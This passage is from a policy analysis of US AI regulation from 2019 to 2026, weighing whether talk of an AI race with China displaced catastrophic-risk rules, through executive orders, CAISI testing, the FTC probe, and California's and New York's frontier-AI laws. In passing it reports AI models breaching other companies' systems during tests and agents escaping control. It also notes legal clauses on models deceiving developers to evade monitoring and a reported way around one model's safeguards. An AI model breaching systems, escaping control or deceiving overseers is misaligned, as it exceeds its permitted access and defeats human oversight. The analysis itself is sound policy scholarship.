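Safety laws that pass despite the competitive frame are a third kind of evidence. By mid-2025, according to the R Street Institute, the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI. That summer, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI rules. Jackson (2025) remarks in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* that a survey of them might uncover 99 different reasons for their votes. California's SB 53 is stronger evidence because it imposes safety duties even though it opens with a claim of leadership.

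These cases are enough to reject the claim that talk of an AI race always defeats safety rules. They can't rule out a weaker effect, because SB 53 might have been stricter in a state whose lawmakers cared less about leadership. Survey experiments can vary only the wording, but they measure opinions rather than changes in statutes.

### What the large counts found

The largest attempt to map AI rules by risk is a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose observatory runs the AGORA archive. For a pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pilot covered more than 950 documents, and the map grew to more than 1,000 in 2026.

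The model gave each document a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it describes clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph. The table gives totals for the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed, which date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026.

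| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| AI that is unreliable or not capable enough | 261 | 71 |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
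| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions among several AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI | 0 | 0 |

The order is similar in the full collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists system security, governance failure, unreliability, privacy and transparency as the most covered risks, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks as the least covered.

Hung and colleagues find that risks with an established place in regulation, such as security and privacy, tend to get more attention. Another scoring exercise, posted online in 2026, rated 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3. A mention in a preamble earned at most 1, and only measures with enforcement earned 3. The average was 0.64, and, similar to Hung and colleagues' finding, coverage was best where institutions already had suitable tools, such as safety evaluations and disclosure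 rules. One person chose the texts and published the scores, so the average matters less than the pattern of coverage.

This pattern fits the sceptical view, because officials seem to regulate what they already know how to regulate. Supporters of the other views could reply that 415 of the 684 federal documents mention national security, and that 282 of those describe measures in some detail. Rivalry might explain this, but the annual defence bill might also explain it.

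The counts are also rough. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. Many are proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered wherever a text uses governance language. Its earlier *AI Governance Map* told readers to disregard the high rank of "governance failure" because the model didn't understand the category well enough. Six documents are a small basis for trusting a thousand classifications, and a fuller validation study was still under way in 2026.

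### Why the counts cannot isolate framing

Carvão and colleagues come closer to measuring a shift between industrial policy and safety. They score documents on five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Their program cuts a text into 200-word passages, compares each passage with descriptions of 31 policy features, and keeps the best match for each feature. They developed the method on 91 model policies and tested it on 883 documents from AGORA.

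Such scores could show whether a bill leans toward subsidies or safety, but they measure only emphasis. Because the program keeps the best match, one passage can raise the score of a long document, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge. A paragraph of promises about safe AI might therefore score as well as a duty to test it. An expert they interviewed also objected that the other four aims are goals, while industrial policy is a tool. A subsidy can pay for safety research, so a high score for industrial policy doesn't mean that a bill neglects safety.

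They also describe two earlier studies of AI bills. Ha (2025) analysed the topics and tone of 204 bills introduced in Congress between 2021 and 2024, using summaries of 10 to 50 words, which are too short to reliably separate a bill's stated purpose from its duties. Pham and colleagues (2026) examined 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 to see how legislators copy language from one another.

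None of these projects pairs a measure of race language with a separate measure of what the law requires. Hung and colleagues' totals combine documents from three presidential terms, so they can't show changes from one term to the next, and they count a minor bill as much as a major executive order. AGORA excludes bills that mention AI only in their findings, so it misses some race language.

A better study would code the purpose clauses and the operative clauses separately. It would then compare successive versions of one bill, or bills that the same party introduced shortly before and after its rhetoric changed. Copying would still be a problem, because if twenty states adopt the same model bill, including its opening lines about American leadership, a researcher has only one drafting decision to study.

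## United States executive orders and plans, 2019 to 2026

Most federal AI policy comes from presidents, because Congress has passed few AI laws outside the annual defence bill. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. It can bind private companies only under a power that Congress has granted, and the next president can revoke the order on taking office. Plans and recommendations to Congress carry even less force.

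Seven executive orders and plans set the general direction of US AI policy between 2019 and 2026. All of them invoke American leadership or dominance in AI, but only President Biden's 2023 order required developers to do anything about catastrophic risk.

| Text | Stated purpose | Industrial measures | Catastrophic-risk controls | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859, February 2019 | Maintain American leadership | Priority for AI in research budgets, access to federal data and computing, training | None | Binds agencies |
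| Order 14110, October 2023 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and American leadership | Shared computing for researchers, easier visas for AI experts | Developers report large training runs and safety test results; screening of synthetic DNA orders | Bound developers until January 2025 |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | A plan due within 180 days | None; officials undo earlier measures | Binds agencies |
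| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the race | Faster permits for data centres, export promotion, research money | Voluntary model tests, DNA screening, research on controlling AI | None by itself |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Leadership through a "minimally burdensome" national standard | None | None; targets state laws | Binds agencies |
| National Policy Framework, March 2026 | Uniform national rules and American dominance | Faster permits, access to federal data | Security agencies should understand frontier models | None; advice to Congress |
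| Order 14409, June 2026 | Innovation, security and "global AI dominance" | Possible grants for finding software flaws | Classified cyber tests, voluntary government access to models | Binds agencies; developers may decline |

### Leadership with and without safety duties

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", in early 2019. He told agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, open federal data to researchers and train workers. He also wanted regulatory guidance that would reduce barriers to using AI while protecting privacy, civil liberties and national security. The order did not address mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. That omission is weak evidence that talk of leadership pushed safety aside, because governments had little reason to write controls for those risks given the AI of the time.

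Biden also used leadership language in Order 14110. He wrote that responsible innovation would allow the United States to lead in AI, and he titled one section "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad". The same order contained the first binding federal duty aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Those results were to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or replicate itself. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

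Biden's lawyers chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents require companies to support national defence, as the order's legal basis. This choice somewhat supports the view that security arguments can bring safety rules into law, since Congress had passed no AI safety statute that Biden could have used instead.

The duty was also modest, since it gave nobody the power to stop a release and no publicly known model had passed the main threshold when Biden signed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order's two main sets of regulations, on AI companies and on cloud companies, as small compared with what Trump's officials built in 2026. Still, Biden's order increased control over catastrophic risk compared with Order 13859, and it kept the promise of leadership.

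### A campaign promise and DeepSeek R1

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan.

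This was softening because developers no longer had to report anything, although some kept giving government testers access to new models under voluntary agreements. Order 14179 contained no subsidies or faster permits to replace the reporting duty, so this was not yet displacement.

The timing suggests that DeepSeek R1, the obvious foreign trigger, did not prompt the orders. R1 is a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning tasks and reportedly cost far less to train. DeepSeek released it on the day of the revocation, and American technology shares did not crash until 27 January, after Trump had signed both orders. Trump had already promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign. The Center for American Progress quotes the pledge to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation".

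The change of president therefore explains the repeal much better than R1 does. Race talk could still have contributed, because Trump and his advisers may have found the argument about innovation persuasive long before they took office. But they cancelled Biden's orders on many subjects unrelated to China, so they would probably have cancelled this one anyway.

R1 more plausibly explains parts of the Action Plan, which officials wrote over the following six months. Those parts include support for American models with downloadable weights, the form in which DeepSeek had published R1, and a programme to test Chinese models. Even here, R1's effect is hard to separate from the effect of talk about a race, since R1 gave a new example to everyone who already spoke of one.

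### Safety measures in the Action Plan

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and "International Diplomacy and Security". The first two are mostly industrial policy, and so is much of the third, which promotes American AI exports. The White House's later summary of the plan, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions only its call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership.

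The plan also includes several measures on catastrophic risk. It commits the government to working with developers to test frontier models for cyber risks and for their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, to prevent terrorists from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus. Biden's Order 14110 had also used conditions on federal research money for this purpose. The plan funds research on controlling AI as well.

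Trump acted faster on the industrial measures. On the day he released the plan, he signed three orders covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and a ban on federal purchases of models with what he considered ideological bias. None dealt with the plan's model tests or DNA screening. In November 2025 he ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for scientific research (the order's text is in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*).

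The changes from Order 14110 to the Action Plan are the clearest displacement in the federal texts, because a reporting duty disappeared and a large industrial programme followed. The displacement was incomplete, since officials kept some interest in biological weapons and in controlling AI, but they pursued it through research funding and cooperation that companies could legally refuse.

### The institute that lost the word "safety"

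The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to develop tests for advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

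The new mission was narrower and the new name fitted the administration's language about competition, but the government's access to models later grew. Under the institute's original agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI then renegotiated those agreements to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. On 5 May 2026 it signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets around its refusals.

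The number of companies with such agreements rose from two to five after the word "safety" was removed from the center's title. The agreements remained voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original ones did not make test results public or cover every frontier developer. The expansion came a month after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, which is a more likely cause than the new title.

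### Using federal power against state laws

With no new federal duties on developers, state laws became the main source of binding rules. Congress failed to pass a moratorium on these laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to counter them. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says in its purpose clause that American leadership in AI will bring national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (Simon, Levi et al., 2025) reports that the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with that goal. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky et al., 2025) lists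 the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission among the other agencies involved.

The order tried to block state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on winning in court, threatening to withhold some federal broadband money, and persuading Congress to preempt the states. The push for preemption met resistance. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the White House delayed the order after an early draft leaked and many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. The final version limited what the proposed federal law could override.

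Trump's advisers were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most aspects of data-centre construction, or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions show which concerns had political protection. They did not cover catastrophic risk, so advisers could propose overriding a state law on testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons, just as they could for a law on hiring software.

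In March 2026 the White House published the National Policy Framework, its recommendations for that federal law. The framework was a second attempt to block regulation, this time through Congress. It proposed preempting state regulation of AI development and advised against creating a new AI regulator. Its main recommendation on catastrophic risk was that security agencies understand frontier models and work with industry to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns," as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

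Abiri's account, in which talk of a race pushes rules aside, fits these two texts better than it fits the others, because here officials used the need to win as a reason to oppose other governments' controls. But a company selling software in fifty states would save money under a single set of light rules even if China had no AI industry, so business lobbying could have produced the same order with efficiency as its stated purpose.

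### How Claude Mythos changed the agenda

The Center for American Progress says the process that led to Order 14409 began with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports more cautiously that Mythos "in part" inspired the draft that Trump declined to sign in May.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The change that drew the most attention cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the cut was critical to winning over sceptical companies.

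Wang (2026), in the Chinese military newspaper article *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("United States issues new version of AI executive order"), wrote that some people in the industry had pressed for 14 days and that the White House settled on 30 as a compromise. Wang also thought Trump wanted to keep AI development steady for the sake of "great-power competition", calm a public that mostly thinks AI is moving too fast, and hold together a party split over regulation. The newspaper has an interest in presenting American policy as a bid for hegemony, but the article gives the domestic causes at least as much space as the rivalry.

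Shortening the period softened a measure that was already voluntary, but Trump's decision to sign it was the larger change. He had abolished the reporting duty 16 months earlier and had called off the May signing to protect America's lead over China. His party and his language about dominance had not changed in between. The best available explanation for why an administration opposed to regulation began asking to see models before release is the arrival of a model that could break into computers.

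### The clauses of Order 14409

The purpose clause of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) praises light regulation and describes an "America First cybersecurity effort" that will strengthen national security and "our global AI dominance". It never mentions China, though it promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by "adversaries".

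Most of the operative clauses are about defending computers. Civilian and military agencies had 30 days to prioritize the security of their own systems. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse in which companies and officials would find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Agencies were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including frontier models. Another clause directs prosecutors to concentrate on people who use AI to break into computers.

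These measures could reduce the harm from a cyberattack, but they put no duty on developers. No clause deals mainly with the theft of intellectual property, despite the promise in the opening section. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

Section 3 covers frontier models. Its first part requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The second part directs agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for sharing those models with the government.

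The order lets the government have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", rather than before a public launch. For example, if a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 September, it could let officials in from 2 August. The order sets no date for a public release and no limit on how long the banks may have the model to themselves. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, beyond saying that companies and the government will choose them together to help protect critical infrastructure.

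The last part of the section rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. As Just Security argues, Trump gave up little by accepting this, since the order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing. The wording also covers only "this section", so it does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law.

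The differences from Biden's order are clearest side by side.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Main dangers | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Must report training, security and test results | May give the government early access |
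| Legal basis for duties on developers | Defense Production Act | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Order 14409 is narrower and less strict than Order 14110. The Congressional Research Service describes an "apparent shift in focus" from making AI behave in line with human values to protecting systems from attack. But the order removed none of the rules in force the day before Trump signed it, and it added an intelligence agency's tests to the voluntary ones at CAISI.

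Trump's order could also work better than Biden's in two respects. A test of ability could catch a small model that has learned to hack by copying a larger one, which a compute threshold would miss. Government testers would also use the model themselves instead of reading the developer's report on it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that, even though Trump's order rejects compulsion, a government benchmark is part of what a workable compulsory system would need and a sturdier foundation than Order 14110.

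The race frame may have contributed to the order's focus on hacking, a danger that foreign enemies can exploit. But Mythos was alarming specifically because of its hacking ability, so officials reacting only to that model would also have started with hacking. Fear of falling behind is also only one possible reason why compliance with the order is voluntary. Others include company lobbying, the president's long-standing dislike of regulation and the absence of a new statute.

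### How officials have carried it out

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that he also required the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These requirements address loss of control, but they apply to the government's own use of AI, not to what companies may develop or sell.

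The voluntary approach came into doubt within ten days, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, forcing the company to withdraw both for everyone. According to Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Anthropic believed it had official assurances that the models were safe. Another company had told the government about a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Claude Fable 5, and officials justified the restriction with verbal evidence and no expert report. When Fable became publicly available again, it had tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models.

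On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Critics who rarely agree about regulation reached similar conclusions. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it could be worse than a formal one, because a formal system would at least have published standards and a right of appeal. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing. He wants Congress to write the rules and let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to court review. Axios' *AI+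 Government* uses the phrase "shadow AI policy".

Conner also says that the controls on Anthropic contradict the clause against compulsory licensing. Strictly they don't, because the clause covers only section 3 and the Commerce Department acted under export law. His stronger, broader point is that a company deciding whether to join a voluntary programme will consider everything the government can do to it, including through powers the programme's text leaves out.

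The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the rest is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Smaller developers complained that this favoured their largest competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that officials might be deciding "who gets a head start in the AI race". Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the document. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible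 Innovation, 2026), begins by praising his support for innovation and says the signatories want to strengthen it, so they too appealed to American success when asking for more openness.

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposed that independent research centres with security clearance check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

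Officials have made a voluntary order stricter in practice without changing its text, as shown when two leading companies withheld models from the public after the government acted. The change may not last, because no statute sets out what a developer must do to get approval and the same officials can relax their demands as quietly as they imposed them. Because the thresholds are classified, outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model must be before it counts as covered.

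One explanation for the hardening is fear of foreign hackers, which is consistent with the nationality rule in the June ban. Another is hostility toward Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The department wanted to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The limits on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that hostility was the only motive, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration.

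Competitive framing was available to opponents but did not prevent any of this. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that restricting American models would slow innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The administration restricted the models even though it had used much the same argument against Biden's rules and the states' laws.

On 29 September Trump changed the vocabulary again, ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that technology executives signed a separate accord at the same time, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead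 of regulating them. The order is almost entirely a change of wording, because a preferred term puts no duty on developers.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

By then the government was also investigating the same companies under a much older law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and enforces antitrust law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

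The commission could act without an AI statute because it has had the power since 1938 to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives consumers if it makes misleading claims that matter to their decisions, for example by advertising safeguards that don't work. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

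Either test could cover some failures that matter for catastrophic risk. If a developer promised that its models could not leave a test environment and one then broke into another company's computers, the promise might count as deceptive. A developer that openly admitted the danger would be harder to accuse. The unfairness test is broader, but it would work better for punishing harm that has already happened than for judging whether an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe.

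Unlike Order 14409, the investigation is binding, because a company cannot simply decline a subpoena. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. In the Action Plan, Trump's officials had called for a review of the commission's earlier investigations to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The review concerned cases begun under Biden, so the new inquiry did not break that instruction, but it clearly departed from its spirit.

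This step strengthened enforcement, which none of the four shifts describes. Accidents are the most plausible cause, since the commission opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during tests. A wish to put pressure on Anthropic may also have contributed, though the subpoena to OpenAI again suggests that it wasn't the whole explanation. Talk of a race with China explains the step poorly, because officials had promised to remove burdens like an investigation that might force American companies to redesign their models.

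## State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York both enacted binding laws on catastrophic risk in 2025, when Congress's main concern about AI was the race with China. These laws are the strongest evidence against Abiri's claim that race talk pushes safety rules aside. But the evidence is mixed, because both laws are much weaker than what the state legislatures first approved.

### The bill California rejected

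Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from sophisticated thieves, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". If the risk of such a harm was unreasonable, the developer could not go ahead.

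Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut those customers off. A court could have imposed a fine for a violation that hurt someone, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger. The fine could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

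### The campaign against SB 1047

Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats from California. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it and expressed concern for "the innovation economy of California", according to the AI Now Institute. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms such as misinformation and discrimination. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, she also feared a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI" because so many discoveries in the field had come from open-source work.

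Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explained the open-source problem in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). A developer could run all the proper safety tests, publish its model, and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. Mozilla's Surman compared this to banning the production of raw materials that might go into something dangerous. He added that Mozilla favoured regulating AI and thought California could lead in doing it well. This objection does not depend on competition with China or any other country.

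Others did appeal to international competition. CCIA (2024), a technology lobby group that had used the same argument against antitrust bills in 2021, warned that SB 1047 put American competitiveness at risk while other countries were competing to develop AI. Some opponents warned that China would take the lead, and Transformer lists the campaign against the bill as an example of the race argument. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as especially public and confrontational.

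Much of the opposition, though, concerned California's own economy. After the veto, CalChamber said the bill would have endangered the state's place as "the global hub of innovation". Companies could move to Texas whether or not the US was competing with China on AI, so legislators in a state that depends on technology companies would have heard this argument anyway.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) didn't mention China. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and took this as a reason to regulate responsibly. He objected mainly that the bill used a model's cost and the amount of computation needed to develop it to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied regardless of whether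 a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

This objection does not explain the difference between the bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it concentrates even more on the largest developers. It dropped the provisions that would have burdened those developers the most, which fits AI Now's judgement that Newsom gave way to "immense pressure".

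A more charitable explanation is that Newsom wanted better evidence first. His veto message called for rules based on science, and in SB 53's findings the legislature cited a California working group's report on frontier AI policy and described its principles as sound. A crude threshold also does less harm when a law mostly requires disclosure. Either explanation could be true even if Newsom didn't believe that China would overtake America, though lobbyists who used that argument may have added to the pressure on him.

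### What was left in SB 53

The state Senate approved Wiener's second bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the law with SB 1047 and the two versions of New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE, first version (2025) | RAISE, final version (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
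| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and some smaller models derived from them | As in SB 53 |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 |
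| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

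SB 53 relies on companies to write their own safety rules. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. The developer must follow the framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

SB 53 enforces the promises in a company's framework but sets no minimum for what they must contain. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then releases one without the test, California's attorney general can seek a fine. A competitor whose framework promises only a brief review by its own staff can legally release the same model after that review. The fine may also be too small to matter, since $1 million is a thousandth of the computing cost in the earlier example. Fines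 apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but SB 53 provides no fine if they don't.

The definition of a reportable incident also weakened. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in 2026 might not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developer.

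In other respects SB 53 is broad. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model evading its developer's control, not only dangers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California has more power over internally used models than Europe does, because several leading developers have their headquarters in the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

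SB 53 was softer than SB 1047, but it clearly increased control over catastrophic risk compared with the law in force before 2025. It also blocks regulation on a small scale by overriding any rules that California's cities and counties adopt on the same subject.

The purpose clauses of both bills open with nearly the same claim about California's leadership in AI. The legislature kept that claim while removing the release ban, the audits and the duties on cloud companies, so the claim can't explain why one bill is stricter than the other. Outside pressure can explain the difference, and some of that pressure was framed in terms of a race.

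### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety and transparency bill on 19 December 2025, shortly after President Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency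 bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the replacement text, takes most of its definitions and duties from California. It dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Some provisions remain stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Before a large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, it must also file a statement with that office identifying its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

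The spread of AI safety rules from California to New York partly supports the hope that one government's rules can become a model for others. But New York already had a stricter bill, so matching California meant weakening it. Smuha had warned that this could happen when governments seek common rules. A company that operates in both states saves money when the rules match, and it has no reason to ask for the stricter version.

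The two laws are also not independent evidence, because New York's findings repeat some of California's almost word for word, including a passage about the safety frameworks that developers had already adopted voluntarily. Still, two legislatures and two governors chose to impose duties on frontier developers while the federal government was trying to remove such duties. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the New York law, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws possible "prime targets". Hochul signed the New York law anyway, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026, a week after the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws.

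### The ten-year moratorium

Neither state could have enforced its law if Congress had passed the moratorium it considered in 2025. In May the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was a pure case of blocking, because it would have stopped the states from acting and created no federal safety duties in their place.

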